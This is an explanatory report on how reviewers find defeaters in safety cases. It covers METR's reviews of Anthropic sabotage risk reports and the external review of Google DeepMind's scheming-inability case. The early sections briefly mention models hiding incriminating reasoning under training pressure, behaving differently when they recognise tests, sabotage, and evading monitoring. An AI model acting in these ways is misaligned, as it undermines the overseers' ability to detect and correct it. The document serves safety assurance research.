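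METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

METR called an issue "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, "significant" if it cast real doubt on a claim without affecting the conclusion, and "critical" if it was likely to affect the conclusion. The table counts the issues in the final version of each review.

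| Review | Critical | Significant | Minor | About reasoning | About missing or unclear information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Sabotage, March 2026 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| Automated research, May 2026 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Of the 34 issues, 30 (88%) were about reasoning. The 34 include only the issues that remained after discussion with Anthropic. An earlier draft of the first review had 23 issues instead of 12, and Anthropic's revisions to the second report led METR to drop eight issues.

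The arguments could be unsound even though METR found no critical issues. In the third review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information and called some issues critical if the answers weren't good enough. Its grades therefore depend partly on what it already believed about the model.

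### What access to the developer revealed

Anthropic's main evidence about automated research was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. But the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have counted as a no.

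Five employees initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic asked only those five to clarify. One never directly answered the question again. In the original version of the third review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR removed the objection from the final version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

In March, METR had listed one minor issue with the same survey and accepted that all five employees had changed their answers. In May, five of its seven issues were about the survey. By then, METR was reviewing a much narrower argument, and Anthropic had shown it the questions. Either change could explain why METR found so many more issues with the survey in May.

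During the first review, METR's access to Anthropic's staff also led to a correction. Anthropic initially told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had no comparable chance to question the company's staff.

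Private answers can also clear up false alarms. In the March review, METR withdrew two minor issues after Anthropic explained the facts.

The first two Anthropic reports also had internal reviews. Anthropic gave METR drafts of both reviews while METR was still working, so any overlap between the two teams' findings could come from METR reading the drafts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the two 2026 reviews but didn't, though METR reworded one minor issue in the March review to protect confidential information.

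### Do different reviewers raise the same kinds of objection?

In his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through Anthropic's August 2026 report claim by claim. He worked from the published document, and says that the trust that can request an external review of it hadn't done so. He accepted several of the claims but thought Anthropic was wrong to treat its list of eight routes to catastrophe as sufficient. He also doubted that its monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour, because Anthropic had failed to notice that a test gave its models unintended internet access 141,006 times. This objection treats the developer's record as evidence against its argument, much as the Nimrod's history of fuel leaks was evidence against the belief that the aircraft was safe.

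Mowshowitz, METR and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case all worried that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test. Each also found a threat model too narrow. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case said that a model could cause severe harm without scheming, METR said that AI progress could become dangerously fast without full automation, and Mowshowitz said that a model could cause harm incidentally while pursuing some other aim.

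Only the Google DeepMind reviewers reported breaches of a notation's rules, which requires a notation to check against. Only METR found a miscounted survey answer, which required private information from the developer. The reviewers also examined different documents and had different expertise, so the differences in their findings are weak evidence about whose technique was better.

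## Which kinds of defeater does each technique tend to find?

People who read a safety case unaided report many instances of loose wording, while language models and eliminative argumentation identify many possible equipment failures. Checks against the rules of a notation find missing definitions and justifications. The evidence for these patterns is thin, and nobody seems to have given the same safety case to separate teams using different techniques and then classified the defeaters each team found.

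### Seven categories

The terms rebutting, undercutting and undermining describe which part of an argument a defeater attacks. Gohar and colleagues instead sort defeaters by the kind of problem they identify. They searched for papers published between 2004 and 2024 and discarded the many that presented part of an assurance case but no defeaters. After adding their own drone arguments, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two researchers independently labelled each distinct defeater, and the team merged overlapping labels into seven categories. The examples below are reworded from theirs.

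| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The reasoning is faulty | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air |
| Contextual | Something fails or differs in operation | The battery comes loose in flight |
| Evidence validity | The evidence is unreliable or incomplete | The tests of maximum wind speed didn't include turbulence |
| Requirements | A safety requirement is missing, wrong or unclear | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system |
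| Structural | The design itself has a weakness | The transmitter short-circuits and there is no backup |
| Adversarial | Somebody causes harm on purpose | An attacker jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Knowledge is incomplete or events are random | Random turbulence makes the drone fail to avoid an obstacle |

The categories overlap, as Gohar and colleagues acknowledge, and wind appears under four of them. Stronger wind than anticipated is a contextual defeater, tests without turbulence are an evidence problem, and random turbulence is uncertainty. An argument that cites the current wind speed but ignores gusts contains a logical fallacy. A reviewer who asks "What about gusts?" could therefore be credited with finding a defeater in any of the four. Khakzad Shahandashti's thesis uses only four categories, three of which are subtypes of Gohar and colleagues' uncertainty category.

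Six arguments are a small sample, and some came from the researchers' own group. The researchers don't report how many defeaters fell into each category, so the taxonomy doesn't show which kinds are common. It also includes only published defeaters, so it would omit any kind that every existing technique misses.

### Recording where a defeater came from

*Defeater Cards*, which the same group published in June 2026, proposes a standard form for describing a defeater. The group based the form on 16 criteria for good documentation, which it drew from 46 papers. Each card records which claim or evidence the defeater attacks, who raised it and why, how severe it is, when and where it applies, and what the engineers did about it.

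One worked example involves a drone that must avoid other aircraft when its pilot can't see it. The safety case assumes that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, but if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify their errors. According to the card, the drone reacted late in two of eight test flights. The other worked example involves a circuit made of DNA whose timing drifted.

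Engineers noticed the sensor problem in data from simulated trials and confirmed it in real flights. The timing problem appeared in laboratory experiments. Neither defeater came from someone reading the argument for flaws, so some defeaters may be very hard to find without running the system.

Nobody has tested whether the taxonomy or the cards help people find defeaters. Gohar and colleagues tried their categories on a safety case they were writing themselves, and both papers leave user studies to future work. They also warn that fixed categories could make reviewers less creative. The developers of the cards say that filling them in exposed hidden assumptions, but they had no comparison group.

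The cards could still help show which techniques find which types of defeater. Each has a field for the type of defeater and another for its source, such as expert review or a software tool. If several organisations filled in both fields consistently, someone could count how many defeaters of each type came from each source.

### What has each technique found so far?

No cell in the table below is rated "measured", which would require a study with a known number of defeaters of that kind and a count of how many the technique found. "Suggested" means that at least one study, usually only one, reports that the technique found or missed defeaters of that kind. The last row falls outside the seven categories because an unstated assumption can concern anything. Fallacy lists and general checklists have no column because every cell would be "unknown".

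| Kind of defeater | Unaided reading | Eliminative argumentation | Language models | Notation rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Suggested: finds loose wording | Unknown | Suggested: older models weak | Suggested: finds undefined terms and unexplained steps |
| Contextual | Unknown | Suggested: finds equipment failures | Suggested: finds familiar failures | Unknown |
| Evidence validity | Unknown | Suggested: finds lapses in checking | Suggested: finds some | Suggested: finds evidence with no explanation |
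| Requirements | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Structural | Suggested: finds missing interactions | Suggested: finds links between subsystems | Suggested: finds reliance on one part | Unknown |
| Adversarial | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Uncertainty | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unstated assumptions | Unknown | Suggested: finds some | Suggested: misses some | Unknown |

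Some of these cells are based on a single finding. For example, the structural cell for language models is based on GPT-4's finding that the collider argument relies entirely on the beam loss monitors. The "lapses in checking" are ones that programmers at BlackBerry QNX admitted.

**Unaided reading.** In the tallies of Greenwell and colleagues, people who read for fallacies mostly found irrelevant evidence and misleading language, but much of the irrelevant evidence was one repeated inference. Of the 45 fallacies, 16 were "using the wrong reasons", including 15 instances of that inference, and 10 were misleading language. Counting the inference once leaves 31 fallacies, of which 2 are wrong reasons (6%) and 10 are misleading language (32%). Adding the five red herrings, which are also irrelevant material, brings irrelevance to 7 of 31 (23%).

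The finding about wording is better supported, because reviewers of the kettle safety cases also reported unclear passages most often. But reviewers agree least about unclear passages, so some of these may not be real flaws. Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers examined only the form of the arguments, so they had little chance of finding a contextual defeater.

**Language models.** In *CoDefeater*, GPT-3.5 matched many known defeaters about the collider and the drone's battery. It also proposed five battery defeaters that the four researchers hadn't listed, most of them operating conditions or failures. The evidence that models miss unstated assumptions is weaker, consisting of one worked example (the choice of signal for the beam permit) and a general remark without a count. The comparison with eliminative argumentation is also biased against the model, because analysts using that method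 wrote the collider list and so couldn't miss anything on it.

The collider study is poor evidence that eliminative argumentation tends to find gaps in documentation. The team sorted its 105 defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them, and any technique scored that way would seem to find gaps. Only 10 of the defeaters were relevant doubts that the documents didn't detail.

**Notation rules.** A rule that authors must define their terms is almost certain to expose undefined terms. It is less clear what the rules miss. Other steps in the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case produced other kinds of doubt. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how the reviewers looked for past events that contradicted the premise that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

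The reviewers found two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike incident clearly meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which has a financial threshold of $1 billion. But one good counter-example is enough to challenge the premise, and checking definitions would not have found it.

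Each technique in the table was applied to a different system, with different people and different material. GPT-3.5 was given bare claims about machinery, whereas Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers were given diagrams about airspace. If they had swapped materials, the model might have reported more faulty reasoning and the people more equipment failures. The table therefore shows tendencies rather than measured differences between techniques.

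### When a defeater is just an equipment failure

Graydon and Lehman observe that published defeaters are sometimes just failure conditions, such as a loss of power. This fits the test set used by Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues especially well. Their paper lists the 20 known defeaters they used to test GPT-4 Turbo, 18 from the collider argument and 2 from air traffic control. By a rough count, 17 of the 20 describe something breaking, malfunctioning, responding too late or drifting out of tolerance. Sixteen attack a claim directly, two attack evidence and two attack an inference.

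This is partly because of how people write claims. If the claim is that a part will work, every way the part can fail is a reason to doubt it. For example, a safety case might claim that a drone's battery has enough charge to complete the mission. An engineer doing FMEA goes through the parts and lists a dead cell, a loose connector and a monitor that reads too high. Adding "Unless" to the front of each gives three defeaters, and the engineer hasn't had to look at the evidence in the safety case.

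The doubt about the two one-minute test flights is different because it would remain even if every part of the drone worked perfectly. People can notice it only by comparing the evidence with the claim.

A reference list full of failures can therefore make a technique look better than it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the list for the drone's battery has 20 defeaters, 15 of which are failures already in the hazard analysis.

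| Technique | Failures found (of 15) | Other doubts found (of 5) | Recall on the whole list | Recall on the other doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 12 | 1 | 65% | 20% |
| Careful reader | 5 | 4 | 45% | 80% |

The model has higher recall, but the reader finds more defeaters that the engineers didn't already know about. If the engineers already had a good hazard analysis, a study that reported only the recall figures of 65% and 45% would lead them to choose the wrong technique.

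Repeated defeaters can inflate recall further. Two of the 20 defeaters in the GPT-4 Turbo test have the same wording, about an electromagnetic field outside its tolerance. Three others mention a magnet's connection to its power supply, so a single guess about lost power could at least partly match all three. Vague defeaters can also inflate recall. *Defeater Cards* notes that several in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which a technique can match with almost any failure.

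Throwing out every failure would be a mistake, though. Gohar and colleagues argue that defeaters differ from the output of a hazard analysis because they target weaknesses in the argument, but the same failure can be both. For example, a loose battery connector is both if a hazard analysis lists it but the safety case omits how the engineers prevent it. The Nimrod's safety case included the fatal risk, but nobody had properly dealt with it, so a reviewer would have been right to ask about it even though it was already listed.

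A fairer test would sort the reference list into three groups before anyone used a technique:

- failures that the hazard analysis contains and the safety case answers
- failures that the hazard analysis contains but the safety case doesn't answer
- everything else

The first group would earn little or no credit. None of the rediscovery studies reports its results this way.

### Does it help to combine techniques?

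In the practitioner study that Viger described, people and the model each found defeaters that the other missed, 23% for people and 30% for the model. He presented this as a sign that the two complement each other. That may be true, but his talk didn't break the figures down by kind of defeater, so they don't show whether people and models find different kinds.

If the percentages are shares of all the distinct defeaters found, then 47% were found by both. Two searchers with no specialities, each finding defeaters at random, would on average produce the same split of 23%, 30% and 47% if one found 61% of all the defeaters that exist and the other found 67%. A second search would help in that case, but a second person or a second run of a similar model might help just as much, as long as it had the same recall and its misses were independent.

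If techniques specialise, the choice of which one to add matters much more. In the invented battery example, a second language model with the same blind spot might find the three remaining failures but still only one of the five other doubts. Adding the careful reader would bring that number to at least four. The best technique to add may therefore have lower recall than a second copy of the first.

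The table gives weak guidance on how to divide the work. Rules about definitions and justifications are an easy place to start, because software can check some of them. A language model or the existing hazard analysis can supply failure conditions. People can then spend their time judging whether the evidence supports the claims, including by reading the cited sources. The table gives no guidance on sabotage or missing requirements, so it seems sensible to give those questions to a security engineer and to someone who knows how people will actually use the system.

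## Why do results rarely carry over to other safety cases?

Recall depends on who used the technique, which argument they examined, and which list of defeaters their results were scored against. The 94% recall for eliminative argumentation comes from a safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, as does most of the data behind the 86% for GPT-3.5. The same technique could do much better or worse on another safety case, and the studies so far are too small and too similar to show by how much.

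### Researchers keep using the same few arguments

Companies seldom publish safety cases, because a full one can contain trade secrets and list the product's remaining risks. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) say in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that this is why most empirical research, including their own interviews with 19 practitioners, asks people about safety cases instead of examining the documents.

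The collider argument is a rare exception, so researchers reuse it. It supplied 103 of the 123 known defeaters in the test of GPT-3.5 and 18 of the 20 in the test of GPT-4 Turbo. Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 propose new defeaters for it and one other argument, and Rohlinger and colleagues trained their classifier on the ratings from that study. These four pieces of evidence are therefore largely about one machine. If its argument happens to suit language models, perhaps because so many of its claims are that some part will work, the models' scores are too high in all of these tests.

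Viger and colleagues chose the collider partly because it had extensive public documentation and CERN's engineers could help. Many products have neither advantage.

Many studies don't even use a whole argument. GPT-3.5 received one claim at a time, and GPT-4 Turbo received nine fragments. The collider argument has 506 nodes. Viger and colleagues call that medium-sized by industrial standards, and Viger says assurance cases can contain thousands of nodes.

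Much of a reviewer's job is working out how distant parts of the argument affect each other, and a fragment leaves this out. If page 40 of the drone's safety case assumes eight-minute flights and page 300 describes a twelve-minute mission, a reviewer who reads only one of those pages can't notice the problem. A reviewer with a two-page fragment also has time to examine every line, so scores on fragments may overstate how often reviewers would find the same flaws in a full safety case.

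### Studies count different things as defeaters

Gohar and colleagues count as a defeater any factor, condition or event that weakens or invalidates a safety claim, such as a loose battery connector. Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers looked only for faulty reasoning, so they would have ignored the connector. A count of 20 defeaters under the broad definition may therefore include fewer reasoning flaws than a count of 10 under the narrow one.

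Wording also affects the results. Practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that people can often rephrase a defeater as a claim, or the reverse. For example, "Unless the battery monitor is miscalibrated" becomes "The battery monitor is calibrated correctly". In the collider study, three of the six defeaters counted as misses were statements the team had already written down as claims. Counting them as finds would raise recall from 94% to 97% (105 of 108) without anyone having found anything new.

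The practitioners also pointed out that a search for defeaters has no clear stopping rule, whereas FMEA has guidelines that help analysts tell when they have finished. Two equally good teams could report 40 and 80 defeaters because one searched for longer.

### It is hard to separate the technique from the people

The people who developed a technique have often run its only test. Scenario-based reading lost its advantage when outsiders repeated the experiment. Nobody seems to have independently replicated a test of any technique for finding defeaters in safety cases.

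Results may also depend on how well the reviewers know the system. The three engineers from Critical Systems Labs who worked on the collider argument had more than 25 years' combined experience of writing assurance cases. Besides its earlier audits, their firm had helped to formally verify a critical component of the protection system. A team that used the same method but was new to particle accelerators might have found far fewer defeaters.

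This kind of knowledge may matter a great deal. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) surveyed people who work in safety, and their responses suggested that safety depends mainly on expert opinion and project memory. The survey reports beliefs rather than measured effects, but if these beliefs are correct, a reviewer who remembers how the last battery monitor failed may do better than a newcomer with an excellent checklist. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the expertise of whoever raised each defeater, which would at least let researchers look for such an effect.

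### Language models change within months

A language model from 2024 may already be obsolete or unavailable, unlike a fallacy list from 2006, which has not changed. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) warns that accepted views about the quality of language models quickly become outdated, and that it is hard to tell which of their flaws will last. For example, GPT-3.5's failure to find the beam-permit defeater may or may not reflect a lasting weakness.

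To deal with this, researchers could keep a set of safety cases private so that later models can't train on the answers. They could then repeat the test whenever an important new model appears, because a single published figure will be out of date before most organisations can act on it.

### Why test the person together with the tool?

A language model's own recall doesn't show how many defeaters an engineer will find with its help. Graydon and Lehman raise 14 questions about how these tools could affect safety work, including whether engineers would still notice counter-evidence and look for more evidence when they need it.

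The table gives an invented example with 16 defeaters. An engineer working alone finds 10 of them, and the model's list contains 12. With the list, the engineer still finds only 10, because the engineer wrongly rejects three good suggestions and, after spending half the session checking the list, has no time to find three of the four defeaters that the model missed.

| Defeaters | Engineer alone | Expected with the model | Possible result with the model |
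|---|---|---|---|
| Both can find | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the engineer can find | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Only the model can find | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **10** | **16** | **10** |

In this example the model has higher recall than the engineer but still adds nothing to the total. The result could also be better than expected if one of the model's suggestions made the engineer think of something new. Only testing the two together can show which happens.

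A technique's effect may also depend on which other techniques an organisation uses with it, as Graydon and Holloway note. Suppose that in a two-hour trial a model proposes 12 valid defeaters that the reviewers hadn't found, nine of them equipment failures and three of them doubts about test results. If the hazard analysis in a real review already covers the nine failures, and reviewers with two weeks find the other three themselves, the model adds no new defeaters, even though its output is the same.

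Results do sometimes carry over. BlackBerry QNX used eliminative argumentation to find more than 20 problems after six earlier assurance cases had satisfied its auditors. That result is informative because the company added the technique to its normal process, which happened in few of the other studies.

### What kinds of study are possible?

In May 2014, Graydon and Holloway held a workshop on how to find out whether standards for safety-critical software are effective. Researchers who want to test ways of finding defeaters face many of the obstacles described in their report.

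Experiments are the best way to show cause and effect, because researchers can control who uses which technique, but their results may not carry over to other safety cases. Students are easier to recruit than professionals but may not represent them. The results may also apply only to the example used, and volunteers have too little time for large examples. Graydon and Holloway doubt that many would spend enough time to write a full-scale safety argument.

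Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, proposed experiments on whether regulators can judge safety arguments, but thought it extremely unlikely that enough regulators would take part. They also describe a dilemma in choosing the material, which has to be realistic enough for the results to mean something but simple enough for the experimenters to know the right answers. They thought other people might be able to stand in for regulators in one of the experiments, on comparing the strength of different arguments for the same conclusion.

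**Natural experiments** compare groups that already work differently. The workshop report suggests comparing the records of systems built to different standards, though it doesn't use the term. The equivalent here would be to compare suppliers that use eliminative argumentation with those that don't. But suppliers that choose a demanding method may be more careful anyway, or build different kinds of system.

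**Retrospective studies** use past defects, incidents and accidents. Reviewers could apply a technique to old safety cases to see whether it exposes the problems that later came to light. However, company records have gaps. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) also argues that safety-critical software has to be so good that nobody expects to find faults after it is built or failures in use, so counting them can't show whether a standard works.

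Surveys are easier to run, but they measure opinion. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed, 17 said that assessing confidence in an assurance case had helped their projects. Their answers don't show how many defeaters the practitioners found or which technique found them.

Graydon and Holloway suggest two remedies. A trusted intermediary could collect companies' records, anonymise them and pass them to researchers. Companies could also let employees take part in experiments during working hours, much as they already let staff review technical papers.

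### How many reviewers would an experiment need?

Suppose unaided reviewers find 40% of the seeded flaws in a safety case, and researchers want to know whether a technique raises this to 55%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. If every observation were independent, the usual formula for comparing two proportions would give the number needed in each group:

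n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

Here p is 0.40, q is 0.55 and m is their average, 0.475. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. This gives about 173 observations per group, where an observation is one reviewer finding or missing one flaw.

Nine reviewers with 20 flaws each may not be enough. A reviewer who finds one flaw is more likely to find others, so 20 results from one person contain less information than 20 results from 20 people. If results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of observations rises by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9. Each group then needs about 502 observations, which takes 26 reviewers.

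The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Flaws per reviewer | Correlation | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 17 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 26 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 42 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 22 |

Doubling the number of flaws saves only four reviewers per group, so planting more flaws is a poor substitute for recruiting more people.

The next table compares these numbers with earlier studies. The last three are from hazard analysis and software.

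| Study | People who searched | Separate groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwell and colleagues, fallacies | 2 | None |
| Yamamoto and colleagues, kettle | 2 | None |
| Viger and colleagues, collider | 4 | None |
| Viger, practitioners with a language model | 8 | None reported |
| External review of Google DeepMind's safety case | 6 | None |
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, hazards | 21 | 3 groups of 7 |
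| Spadini and colleagues, code review | 85 | 4 groups of 17 to 25 |
| Winkler and colleagues, software design | 127 | 3 groups, about 42 each on average |

None of the safety-case studies had close to 26 reviewers per group. Even if Viger's eight practitioners had worked in two groups of four, with 20 seeded flaws each, the study could have reliably detected only a very large improvement in the share of flaws found, from 40% to roughly 77%. It would probably have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

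The calculation also leaves out the differences between safety cases. If all 26 reviewers in each group read the drone's safety case, the experiment can show that a technique helps with that safety case. Recruiting 100 more people to read it wouldn't show that the technique also helps with a safety case for a railway signal.

### A feasible experiment

An experiment could use four full safety cases from different industries, each about the size of the collider argument. Owners might be more willing to share them under a confidentiality agreement if the systems were no longer in service. With 28 reviewers in each of four groups, seven people in every group could read each safety case, which makes 112 reviewers in total. The researchers would assign reviewers to groups at random, after balancing the groups for knowledge of the industry:

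- one group would review the safety case unaided
- one would use a checklist
- one would use a language model
- one would use both

All reviewers would receive the supporting documents and the existing hazard analysis, so that they earned no credit for repeating a failure the engineers had already dealt with. Each would have two working days, including training. Reviewers with a model would all use the same version, and the researchers could also run the model alone, at little extra cost, to see how much the people add.

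Specialists who take no further part in the study would plant 20 flaws in each safety case, some of which should be deletions of existing material. The original flaws would stay in, and reviewers would report any they found. Judges, including an engineer from the original project, would decide which reports are valid. This wouldn't reveal the original flaws that everyone missed, but it would let us compare the four groups' findings on equal terms.

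Two judges who didn't know which group had written each report would rate its validity and severity separately, using severity weights fixed in advance. The researchers should also choose one main comparison in advance, such as unaided review against review with both tools. If they compared each of the other three groups with the unaided one and divided the 5% risk of a false positive equally among the comparisons, they would need 34 reviewers per group instead of 26.

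Two days is much longer than most experiments last, but short for a real review. If reviewers recorded when they found each flaw, the researchers could see whether the unaided group was catching up by the end of the second day. A technique that only helps people find the same flaws sooner is useful mainly because it saves time.

A small pilot would help set the timetable. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner first tried their experiment on three people, who asked for more than an hour and a half per task, a lecture on safety engineering and a complete worked example. The main experiment allowed about four hours per task, including training. A pilot could also give a first estimate of the correlation within reviewers.

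Recruitment would probably be the hardest part. Diemert and colleagues invited 29 people from their professional networks and interviewed 19. At that rate, recruiting 112 reviewers would take about 170 invitations, and two days' work is much more to ask than an interview. The reviewing would take 224 working days, about two and a half times the effort that went into the collider argument.

Four safety cases are still a small sample. If a technique made no difference, it would come out ahead on all four by luck about one time in 16. But a consistent result across four industries would better predict the result in a fifth than another large score on the collider safety case would.
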